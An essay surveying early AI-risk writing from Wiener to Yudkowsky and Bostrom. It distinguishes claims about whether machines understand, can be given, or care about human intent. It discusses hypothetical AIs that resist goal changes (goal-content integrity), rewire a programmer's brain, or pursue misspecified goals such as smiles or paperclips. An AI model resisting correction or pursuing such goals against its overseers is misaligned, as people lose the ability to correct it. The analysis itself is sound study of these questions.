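# What AI risk writing before 2020 claimed about whether machines would understand human intent

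## What could it mean to say that an AI will not understand what we want?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might carry out its instructions in a way its makers never intended. By the 2000s a small group of researchers and philosophers had built a theory around this problem, which they often illustrated with genies, wishes and machines that did exactly the wrong thing.

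Large language models, programs such as GPT-4 or Claude that learn from enormous amounts of text, seem to count against the idea that an AI will not understand what we want. If you ask one for a polite letter to a landlord, it writes roughly the letter you had in mind. Critics concluded that the older writers had wrongly predicted machines without common sense. The writers replied that they had always expected a powerful machine to understand people, and had doubted only that it would care. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made a narrower complaint, that the same writers had also thought it hard to write human values down, and they disputed that too.

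Part of the trouble is that "an AI will not understand what we want" can mean at least four different things.

### The vocabulary of the older writing

A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also allows for genetically engineered biological minds, but these warnings concern machines.) The older writers usually imagined that people would first build a *seed AI*, a weaker program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code until it becomes a superintelligence. According to the entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, the site where much of this argument took place, the term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prolific author in the dispute. The program that people write is therefore far less capable than the machine they fear it will become.

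A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined a machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Writers often express a final goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the system tries to make that number as high as it can. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described a programmer who wants a seed AI to promote happiness and so must look for a utility function that matches that goal.

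The *world model* is the part of a system that predicts facts, including facts about what people want. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) diagrams a simple choice in which a mind predicts what would follow from doing A and from not doing A, then adds up how desirable the results are. Doing A totals 23.75 and not doing A totals 8.94, so the mind does A. The predictions come from the world model, and the desirability comes from the goals.

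*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for an AI that has, and keeps, goals that are good for humans. He published his 2001 work on the idea through the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*MIRI*). People argue about what "MIRI" believed because its staff and associates wrote much of the disputed material.

### Four claims

An *Understanding claim* is about whether a machine can work out what people mean or want. It concerns the world model and nothing else.

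A *Timing claim* is about when that understanding arrives, and in particular whether it comes early enough to help people set the machine's goal. Someone who expects a superintelligence to understand us very well may still expect the seed AI to be not nearly intelligent enough to help anyone write its goal. The speed of the change also matters. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was the most likely course, and he advised planning for a passage to superintelligence within weeks or hours, which would leave little time to ask the machine for advice.

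A *Specification claim* is about whether people can express what they want in a form that a machine can use as its goal. People can know what they want and still fail to specify it adequately, as happens with contracts. Barnett's complaint about MIRI mainly concerns Specification claims.

A *Caring claim* is about whether the machine is motivated to act on what people want, regardless of what it knows. Nate Soares of MIRI made one on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, arguing that if machines "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. His argument applies equally whether or not the machine understands people.

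The pessimistic versions of the four claims are that the machine never understands what people want, that it understands too late to help, that nobody can write the goal down, and that the machine is not moved by what people want. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false.

An AI might fail its makers only because it lacks understanding. It would be like a devoted but slow-witted servant that has an accurate statement of its makers' wishes but keeps misjudging what would serve them.

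If the programmers write a good goal without the machine's help and install it properly, it hardly matters that the machine comes to understand people only after it is fully developed.

Specification can also fail when understanding and motivation do not. Suppose nobody can put human wishes into code, but engineers copy a human brain into software. Bostrom pointed out that such a machine might inherit that person's motives. If the person was decent, the machine would understand people from the start and care about them, even though nobody had written down its values.

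A machine might also understand people early and have an excellent written statement of what they want, while its builders carelessly gave it a different final goal.

The idea that a machine could understand what we want without caring about it has the most philosophical argument behind it. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He drew support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. One objection is that some beliefs, such as moral ones, might motivate by themselves, in which case a clever enough machine might reason its way to good behaviour. Bostrom replied that the machine might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, that high intelligence might not bring them, or that the machine might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.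 A simpler reply is that "people want X" is a belief about people, and a philosopher who thinks moral beliefs motivate need not think that this one does.

The thesis is only about what is possible, though. It doesn't establish how likely a particular machine is to know what we want and not care, so anyone who predicts that outcome needs a further argument about how people will build the machine.

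Yudkowsky had already drawn a similar distinction in 2001, between building an AI that decides correctly, one that can learn Friendliness, and one that wants to learn it. He thought that making an AI able to learn Friendliness was probably harder, in absolute terms, than making it want to. But anyone who built a machine powerful enough to need Friendliness would already have had to solve learning in general, so he regarded making the AI want to learn it as the problem specific to Friendly AI.

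### A machine that counts smiles

A small example with invented numbers shows how these claims interact. It is adapted from one of Bostrom's that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarised in 2014.

Suppose programmers want people to be happy, and they give a machine a final goal that counts smiles. The machine has two plans. Plan A is to tell jokes, which yields 1,000 smiles and has a value to people of +10. Plan B is to paralyse every face on Earth into a grin, which yields 8 billion smiles and has a value to people of −1,000,000.

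Suppose first that the machine's world model is poor. It has observed that jokes bring 10 points of approval for 1,000 smiles, so it infers that each smile is worth a hundredth of a point and predicts that people will value Plan B at +80 million. It then paralyses everyone, expecting them to approve.

With a perfect world model, the machine would correctly predict that people rate the plan at minus a million. But its goal still counts smiles, so it would paralyse everyone anyway, because that produces 8 billion smiles rather than 1,000. What people think of the plan matters only where it affects the number of smiles, for instance because horrified people might try to switch the machine off. If anything, the better forecast makes things worse, since the machine can now anticipate resistance.

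Changing the goal from smiles to approval helps if the machine's forecast is good. With an accurate world model, the machine predicts a value of +10 for telling jokes and minus a million for using the paralytic, so it tells jokes. The poor model puts the paralytic at +80 million, so the machine uses it despite the better goal.

| Final goal | Forecast of how people value Plan B | Score of Plan A | Score of Plan B | What the machine does |
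|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | +80 million (wrong) | 1,000 | 8 billion | Paralyses faces |
| Smiles | −1 million (right) | 1,000 | 8 billion | Paralyses faces |
| Approval | +80 million (wrong) | +10 | +80 million | Paralyses faces |
| Approval | −1 million (right) | +10 | −1 million | Tells jokes |

Three of the four machines do the same terrible thing for different reasons. So if a machine paralyses faces in a story, readers cannot tell from that alone whether the author thought the machine had misunderstood anybody.

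Good behaviour is ambiguous in a similar way. A smile counter that has no means of paralysing anyone will tell jokes, and an onlooker could mistake it for an approval seeker. Barnett stressed that language models carry out what users mean, and he is right that this is more than knowing what they mean. Whether it settles the Caring claim depends on whether the model's goals would still match the user's once the model had other ways to pursue them.

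The table takes its numbers as given. Approval is easy to name as a goal in English, but the programmers need a rule that produces +10 for the jokes, minus a million for the paralysis, and the right number for every other plan the machine might think of. Writing that rule is the Specification problem. The rule must also exclude approval that the machine gets by tampering with the people who give it. The figures above assume that those people have not been tampered with. An accurate world model could supply the numbers, but Timing matters because the programmers would need the model before they fixed the goal.

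Suppose the developers gave the machine the smile goal when its world model was poor, and now that the model has improved, they want to replace that goal with approval. Judged by the machine's current goal, the swap is a disaster, because it would produce 1,000 smiles instead of 8 billion. Even if a failed attempt to resist would leave it with no smiles, resisting produces more smiles on average than agreeing whenever the chance of success is better than one in 8 million. Bostrom called the general point *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them.

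Caring a little about what people want would not be enough either. Suppose the machine's goal is the number of smiles plus some weight on approval. It would choose jokes over paralysis only if one point of approval counted for about 8,000 smiles or more. Below that, it would still paralyse people, even though in a sense it cares what they want.

### How to read an old passage

Working out which of these machines an author had in mind usually takes more than the sentence that people quote.

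The meaning of these claims depends partly on who is failing to understand. This literature discusses genies, seed AIs, finished superintelligences and human programmers, sometimes within a few lines of each other. A statement that nobody understands human values well enough to code them is about the programmers' ignorance, so it is a Specification claim. The stage of development also matters, because "It will know what you meant" may be true of the superintelligence but false of the seed AI at the time people choose its goal.

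Fables need careful reading because the devices in them are not predictions. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone wants to rescue their mother from a burning building with an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. They define the outcome by her distance from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her out. The Pump has no mind and does not take instructions in English, so the story does not predict that AIs will be too stupid to understand the word "rescue". Outside the story, Yudkowsky claims that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe. This is a Specification claim because it is about how much a wish would have to contain.

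Yudkowsky himself connected the story to AI in the same essay. He compared patching the wish to programming arithmetic by entering one sum at a time, and to programming chess by storing a move for every possible position.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay, objecting that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that his point was about how complex a thing one would have to get an AI to want. The note is good evidence of what he thought in 2024, but weaker evidence of what he told readers in 2007. One reviewer of Barnett's post complained about corrections of this kind: "Not with evidence, not with a better reading, just a denial." That seems a little harsh here, since the 2007 text gives the note some support. Near its end Yudkowsky wrote that a safe genie must "share the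 same values that led you to make the wish", which is about what the genie wants.

Statements from before language models count for more, because they could not have been written to explain away the abilities of chatbots. A commenter under *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* (2015), explaining Yudkowsky's view to a doubter, wrote that the AI "will understand perfectly well" that its programmers never wanted everyone on a dopamine drip, and "just won't care". These are a reader's words, so they cannot settle what Yudkowsky had written in any particular essay, but they show that the "knows but does not care" reading existed several years before GPT-4.

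## What did the earliest warnings say, from Wiener in 1960 to the first Friendly AI proposals?

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began as a lecture in Chicago about machines that learn. Some of these machines could already beat their programmers at checkers after ten to twenty hours of practice, and Wiener thought this put them beyond their builders' complete control.

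In his 1960 article, Wiener worried mostly about speed. A fast machine may finish a job long before anybody works out what it is doing, and by then criticism can't help. He uses the word "understanding" several times, always to mean people's understanding of machines or of the world, and he doesn't ask how well the machine understands people.

Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory has no idea of its owner, so it would be odd to say that it misunderstood him. Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its makers couldn't train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the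 country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed.

Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is a Specification claim, because the mistake is in the purpose people choose.

### Is magic stupid or just obedient?

The passage that sounds most like an Understanding claim comes a little earlier in the article. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory then comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener paired this story with that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. He wrote that such tales assume "the agencies of magic are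 literal-minded".

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener expected automation to be literal-minded in the way magic is. Magic gives people exactly what they request, he wrote, not "what you should have asked for or what you intend". His example was a machine set to win a game, which will not "pay the slightest attention" to anything except victory under the rules. If the game is a war game, the machine will pursue victory even if that means the extermination of its own side, unless the programmer has written survival into the definition of victory.

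Nobody in this example talks to the machine in English. The programmer gives it a criterion for winning, which it pursues literally, so the question of what it understands never comes up. Wiener also wrote that two agencies foreign to each other will get poor results if their communication about a shared purpose is incomplete. The listener could be as much to blame for that as the speaker, but Wiener's advice is for the speaker. In 1964 he told engineers that they would have to get used to formulating human purposes, and that the designer of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step, because he can no longer feel his way forward and turn back.

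Wiener's tales of literal-minded magic include one that doesn't fit, the *Arabian Nights* story of the fisherman and the jinni. The jinni has sworn to kill whoever frees him, and he understands the fisherman perfectly well. The fisherman survives by flattering him back into the jar. So Wiener was probably not sorting his stories very carefully.

Wiener came closest to a Caring claim when he compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought nobody could fully have both. He pictured a clever Greek philosopher, enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who ended up directing his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. The Roman's problem in this example was disobedience rather than a lack of understanding.

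Wiener did doubt that machines could grasp meaning, but he said so in a different chapter of the 1964 book and did not use that doubt to explain the monkey's paw. He wrote that brains can work with vague, half-defined ideas and that computers, or "at least the mechanical computers of the present day", can't. His main example was translation. He saw no prospect of formal rules that would define a good translation, so he proposed that a human expert teach the machine by correcting its exercises, as a schoolteacher does. He thought the machine might eventually need only an occasional refresher course. This is an Understanding claim about the computers of 1964, with a sketch of how later ones might improve.

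### Minsky's misinterpreted goals

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote the early sentence that looks most like a plain Understanding claim. It appears in his afterword to the 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981). Most of the afterword is about how minds use symbols to handle things they don't understand, and the warning takes up only a few paragraphs.

Minsky predicted that people would soon stop writing large programs step by step. Instead, they would express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He warned that if we leave our servants a wide choice of methods, we may discover too late "that our goals were misinterpreted, perhaps even maliciously". He gave Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw as examples.

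On its face, Minsky's warning is an Understanding claim, because misinterpreting a goal means getting its meaning wrong. The word "maliciously" complicates this, since nobody can twist a goal on purpose without a fair idea of what it was. His examples are also mixed, since the devil knows what Faust wants but the broom presumably knows nothing. Minsky also tied the danger to the servant's freedom to choose its methods, and didn't say that machines would be bad at understanding people. A page earlier he had forecast machines whose whole job was to understand them.

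The wording was deliberate. Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984) has the same phrase about misinterpretation, but it puts this risk first and self-deception second, while the printed book reverses the order.

The self-deception Minsky described was our habit of telling ourselves that we know what we want and merely can't express it clearly. He thought this habit rested on a false picture of the self as having "pure and unmixed wishes" and lacking only a better way to communicate them. If he was right, even a perfect interpreter might find no definite wishes to interpret. The Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought* summarises his worry as our difficulty in expressing our true desires. That is slightly off, since part of his complaint was that we may not have settled true desires to express.

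His warning about what he called the ultimate risk is a Caring claim. People will be tempted to build goal-achieving programs that make themselves ever more powerful, partly to avoid having to work out their own desires. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie might well begin by asking the genie what they want most. A slight accident of careless design would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. He mentioned HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's story, which judges its human crew inadequate to the mission, and Vinge's own villain, which has motives of its own. He gave misreading, muddled wishes and rival motives a paragraph each, which separates them more clearly than Wiener's single word "literal-minded".

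### An AI that treats its goal as a guess

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* assumed that programmers would make mistakes about the goal, and discussed how to build an AI that could recover from them.

Yudkowsky saw that an AI which is certain of its goals will stop its programmers from changing them, the problem that Bostrom later called goal-content integrity. His way out was to make the AI uncertain. Its goal is to do whatever "Friendliness" really refers to, and its current description of Friendliness is only a hypothesis about that, which might be wrong in the way that a belief about the sky might be wrong. He called this *external reference semantics*. The programmers' statements then count as evidence. He worked through an AI that is 90% sure some action X is Friendly, and that expects the programmers to comment more readily on bad actions than on good ones. Out of 100,000 imagined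 cases:

| | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X really is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X really is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| AI's new confidence that X is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

One remark from a programmer practically settles the matter, even against the AI's strong initial opinion. Silence counts as weak approval.

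The AI then includes its doubt about the description when it evaluates plans. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. For most choices the doubt about the description cancels out, because it applies equally to every option. It does affect the choice when an option would cut the AI off from its programmers. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90% chance of picking the right version of Friendliness if it asks them and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so it has a reason to keep asking and no reason to resist correction.

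This design requires rather little understanding at the start. The AI has to read a sentence such as "You have not been Friendly" and connect it to its goal. It also has to believe that programmers know what Friendliness is and that their knowledge causes what they type. At first it believes this because they typed that too. Yudkowsky admitted that this reasoning was circular but did not think the problem was fatal. The AI doesn't need to know in advance what people value, because he expected it to learn that as it would any other complicated fact. He drew up the simplest version for a prehuman AI that a company might sell as a data-mining tool.

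The harder requirement is that the AI must be motivated to pursue what the programmers' statements are evidence about, not the statements themselves. Yudkowsky warned that a careless version would end up pursuing whatever signals adjust its goals, and that calling the numbers "probabilities" would not change this.

He illustrated the difference with comic dialogues. In one, a programmer tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI says it will turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests that this isn't what he meant by love, it replies, "So what?" and then, "Off we go!"

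A patched AI tries to maximise the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and decides to rewire his brain. It tells him that it understands why he objects, and that he will soon stop objecting. With a better design, the AI accepts that his words only approximate what a sane version of him would want. It agrees at once to change its goal, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The most careful AI thinks for a few seconds, remembers that it has been wrong before, and asks him before acting.

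These dialogues are probably the best evidence from before 2006 for the "knows but does not care" reading. The AI that says "So what?" has just heard from the programmer that it misunderstood him, and this makes no difference to it. But the dialogues don't fit that reading perfectly, because every AI in them, including the one that behaves well, begins by wildly misreading a simple instruction. Yudkowsky was evidently willing to portray a young AI as very bad at understanding people, at least for a joke. His repairs change what the AI does when it might be wrong, without addressing the misreading itself.

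Elsewhere in the work, Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic who imagines an AI converting the solar system into computer hardware to solve a mathematical problem. He observed that the story is frightening only because everyone in the audience can tell that this would be unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand the complexity behind such judgements, he added, its designers might not need to compromise. Taken alone, that sounds as though understanding were the whole problem, but next to "So what?" it reads more naturally as a remark about an AI that already has the right kind of goal.

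### Paperclips

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would convert first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could end up with such a goal if well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". No one in the paper asks the machine for paperclips, so it isn't misunderstanding a request.

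He was openly optimistic that a superintelligence would understand human intent. He thought it would answer moral questions better than people, insofar as reasoning can answer them. We could ask it to estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. We could also ask it to help us "determine the real intention of our request" when we set its goal, which would reduce the danger from careless wording.

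But he immediately added that the choice of the machine's top goal remained of the utmost importance, because the machine might be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. He also repeated the old advice to be careful what we wish for, because we might get it. He meant mostly that people might choose badly, for example by asking for a world that looks desirable now but turns out to lack something essential to human flourishing.

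He never quite said that the paperclip machine would know what its programmers had really wanted, though readers could easily infer it from his claims about superintelligence.

### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI whose main job would be to work out what people would want. In one example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky advised anyone who found a genie to lock it away unless it paid attention to volition as well as decisions.

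Very roughly, under the proposal the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. It would start from facts about actual people, possibly including complete readouts of their brains, and add its own knowledge, such as which box holds a diamond that someone wants. Yudkowsky warned that the result could be a poor guide if it was too unpredictable, contradicted itself, or was so far from a person's present views that they couldn't recognise it as theirs. If things got too chaotic, a young AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

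Extrapolating volition demands far more understanding than the 2001 design. Yudkowsky thought that an ordinary program for this would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and that programmers would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to do it. So he was very pessimistic about writing out human wishes by hand, and relied on a machine being able to learn them.

He also thought that a failure of understanding might be harmless. If human judgement depended on some special property of brains that no computer could match, he wrote, the attempt would fail early and visibly, when the AI couldn't predict people's moral judgements. He was more afraid of building an AI with the wrong target. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might acquire a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

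His attack on giving an AI "Ten Commandments" is the strongest passage for someone looking for an Understanding claim. He complained that people who propose this imagine how an attentive human student would take the commandments and assume that an AI would take them the same way. But the commandments make sense only to a listener who is already human, and an AI without human emotions would not have the "commonsense interpretation" that people supply without noticing.

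The algebra beside this suggests that Yudkowsky was making a point about motivation. He imagined human values as a sum of hundreds of parts, *U*₁ to *U*₂₄₅, of which the commandments convey rough copies of the first ten. The AI then acts "in total disregard" of the other 235. He objected to what the goal leaves out, and a machine could know all 245 parts and still have a goal with only ten. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* made much the same point three years later with the example of a burning building. But he used the language of interpretation, so a critic who quotes only the first half can fairly read it as saying that the AI wouldn't understand what was meant.

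Handing the work to the AI doesn't remove the specification problem either, because the programmers still have to define the procedure for extrapolating people's wishes. A procedure can be called extrapolation and still not work, as in Yudkowsky's example of one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### When would the machine understand?

The early texts are vaguest about timing. Like Wiener before him, Minsky was talking about people discovering a mistake when he wrote that we might find out too late.

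Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could help interpret the request behind its own goal. Whether this would work depends on when the programmers ask, which his paper doesn't specify. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. Before that step, the machine may not be much better than we are at working out what we mean. Afterwards, it already has a goal, and will help honestly only if that goal gives it a reason to.

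Yudkowsky did set a deadline in 2001, though he tied it to a different ability. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, external reference semantics become necessary once the AI can resist changes to its goals or form the idea that it should protect them. That could happen before or after the AI understands people well. His design was meant to work in either case, since an AI that doubts its own goal will keep accepting corrections while it learns. The order matters much more to anyone who hopes to skip the design and ask a capable but not yet dangerous machine what people want.

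## What did the Friendly AI essays of 2006 to 2012 say about machines that get wishes wrong?

In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. The chapter begins by warning readers about their own understanding of AI. The greatest danger of AI, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote, is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

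Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) describes two ways to fail at Friendly AI. In a philosophical failure, people build what they meant to build, and it turns out to be a bad idea. Yudkowsky's example was programming an AI directly to bring about communism. In a technical failure, the code "does not do what you think it does", even though the machine runs it faithfully. Both definitions concern what the builders misunderstood, either what is good or how their own program works, and neither depends on how well the machine understands people.

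### Tanks and smiley faces

The chapter's examples are harder to classify than its definitions. One is the story of the tank classifier, which Yudkowsky told at more length in *Magical Categories* in August 2008. US Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 50 of the forest without tanks. The network correctly sorts all 100 photos they kept back as a test, but when the Pentagon tries it, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

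The story is probably a legend, and Yudkowsky himself had said it might not be true. The writer Gwern Branwen collected several versions in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. The closest Branwen came to a source was the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who recalled about fifty years later that he had suggested a network might be relying on the lighting. The general point holds even if the story is false, because a learner can fit all its examples and still have picked up the wrong rule.

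Yudkowsky's other example came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that intelligent machines should have unconditional love for all humans as their primary emotion. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a superintelligence hard-wired with that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

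Hibbard saw a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter and objected in June 2006. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any human, and that this system would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, posted on his website, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing an AI that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one.

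If that is what the chapter meant, it made a clear Understanding claim, and rather a silly one. Yudkowsky's first reply didn't help his case. He mocked the idea that the superintelligence would know "That's not what we really mean", which sounds as though he thought it wouldn't know. But his explanation was about something else. He wrote that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code."

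He turned this remark into a 2008 essay, "Ghosts in the Machine". He argued that people who think about programming an AI tend to imagine a little ghost inside it who reads the program and decides how to carry it out. The ghost would notice a silly instruction and ask about it, but a real program contains no such reader unless somebody writes one. So a machine could understand very well what its programmers meant, but that understanding would not affect its choices unless some part of the program used it.

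Hibbard then asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting "a failure of intelligence" or "a failure of friendliness". Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006 that he was discussing failure of friendliness. He also doubted that reinforcement learning, the training by reward that Hibbard favoured, could produce intelligence at all, but he treated that as a separate disagreement.

In the same email Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smile, but said any ordinary program could too, because the two pictures have different pixels. The difficulty is classifying them the way the programmers want, and nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example. He suggested imagining that the Army had wanted a weather detector. A slightly different network, trained on the same photos with the same labels, might have learned to spot tanks, and the researchers would have complained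 that it was too stupid to tell sunshine from cloud.

He added that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same examples. That is right if the network has only the hundred photos, because both rules fit them perfectly and more computing power can't show which one the researchers meant. But a superintelligence would have other evidence, including the researchers themselves.

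In his next message, Hibbard wrote that people agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as they do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". The condition is important because it means the machine must already be trying to agree with people. By 2004 Hibbard had a design meant to meet this condition. Some of the machine's learning processes would work out what human happiness is, and would be rewarded when people agreed with them. Others would learn how to act, and would be rewarded when people were happy by that definition. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might make tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

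I think Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against the design the chapter criticised. He had proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness and that engineers should then fix the result in place. The superintelligence would be very clever, but the part that set its values would stay as crude as when engineers installed it. The charge has more force against the 2004 design, which keeps learning, and by 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wiring. Even then, he needed the reward to come from real agreement by real people, and somebody would have to define that agreement in code.

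Yudkowsky worried that programmers would correct the AI too late. While it is young, he wrote, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets to tell it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the programmers' "frantic frowns" are too few to matter beside the vast number of smileys.

An earlier exchange in the same dispute shows even more clearly that Yudkowsky wasn't imagining a stupid machine. In a May 2003 message, which Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky said that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy an AI with Hibbard's goal. The design would seem to work as long as the AI couldn't make them, or as long as it "calculates it cannot win such a battle once begun". An AI that makes this calculation knows that people would fight to stop it.

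### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* appeared in 2007, after the chapter was drafted and before it was published. The way the Outcome Pump works makes it difficult to read the story of the mother in the burning building as one about a wish that a machine misheard, though it is easy to remember that way.

The Pump works by resetting time, and its user sets how likely a restart is after each outcome. If heads leads to a restart 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will end up tails 99 times out of 100. The user can also ask for as much of something as possible. With a machine that dispenses money, for example, $10 might lead to a restart 99.999999% of the time and $100 only 99.99999% of the time. This makes $100 ten times likelier, relative to $10, than it would be without the Pump.

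To save the mother, the user holds up a photo of her head and shoulders, has the Pump's scanners match it to the rest of her body, and makes restarts rarer the further she is from the centre of the building. Suppose, for illustration, that a rescue by a firefighter is a thousand times more likely than a gas explosion. If the settings favour the explosion by a million to one because it throws her much further, the explosion becomes a thousand times more likely than the rescue. The Pump never interprets anything, and the user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" only "for luck".

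The Pump also has a Regret Button, and it strongly avoids any future in which someone presses the button. The button is meant to let human disapproval affect the outcome, but it fails because the Pump responds to button presses, not to regret. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

Yudkowsky then tried adding conditions to the wish. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user also cares whether she is badly burned, and whether the rescue traumatises her, as it might if a giant purple monster carried her out. The user would accept the family dog dying while fetching help, but would prefer that it lived. Yudkowsky also asked whether it would be acceptable to save her if a convicted murderer died as a result, or if every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor was lost. The person making the wish hasn't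 thought about any of this, but all of it affects which rescue they would want.

Yudkowsky's conclusion uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, a computer science term for the length of the shortest program that would produce a given result. Here the result is every judgement a person would make about every possible outcome. Yudkowsky thought this program must have a finite length, since brains are finite, but would still be very long. He argued that any much shorter wish leaves out some of those judgements, and a powerful enough device may grant the wish in a way that goes against one of them.

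The goal itself has to contain all the information about the user's judgements. Even if a machine had a perfect record of those judgements in its world model, the goal "distance from the centre of the building" would still contain none of them.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" opens with three kinds of genie. Some will safely do whatever you should have asked for, some are dangerous whatever you ask, and some "aren't very powerful or intelligent". Yudkowsky evidently didn't think that stupidity made a genie dangerous, since he put the feeble ones in a separate group. The safe genie must be able to work out what you should wish for, so he thought this kind of understanding was at least possible. He expected the dangerous ones to cause more harm as they got smarter, because they would find plans that neither he nor the reader would think of.

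But a reader could also fairly have concluded that writing down a safe goal for an AI was close to hopeless. Yudkowsky called it futile to keep drafting more careful wishes. He didn't say how hard it would be to give a genie all your criteria for judging outcomes, or whether a machine that had learned them from observing people could use them in its own goal. The essay therefore doesn't rule out solving the problem that way, but it gives no reason to expect success.

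The next year, in *Magical Categories*, he cited the wishes essay to support a Specification claim about the difficulty of describing a concept directly, as opposed to teaching it by example.

### What examples can't teach

*Magical Categories*, a reply to Hibbard, is about learning from examples. Yudkowsky supported his argument by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides these images into those that fit it and those that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

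The same calculation is easier to follow with three pixels, which give 8 possible images and 2^8, or 256, ways of sorting them into two piles. If a teacher labels three of the images, five remain, and 2^5, or 32, ways of sorting still agree with the labels. After seven labels, two ways remain, and they disagree about the one image the learner hasn't seen. The examples can't settle that case, so the learner has to rely on its *inductive bias*, the built-in tendency to prefer one rule over others that fit equally well.

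In Yudkowsky's version, the AI's training examples are three smiles, several frowns, some cats, a boat and a car. It grows into a superintelligence and comes across a galaxy, a nanofactory and a molecular smiley face. The examples are consistent with classifying the smiley face as either a smile or a non-smile.

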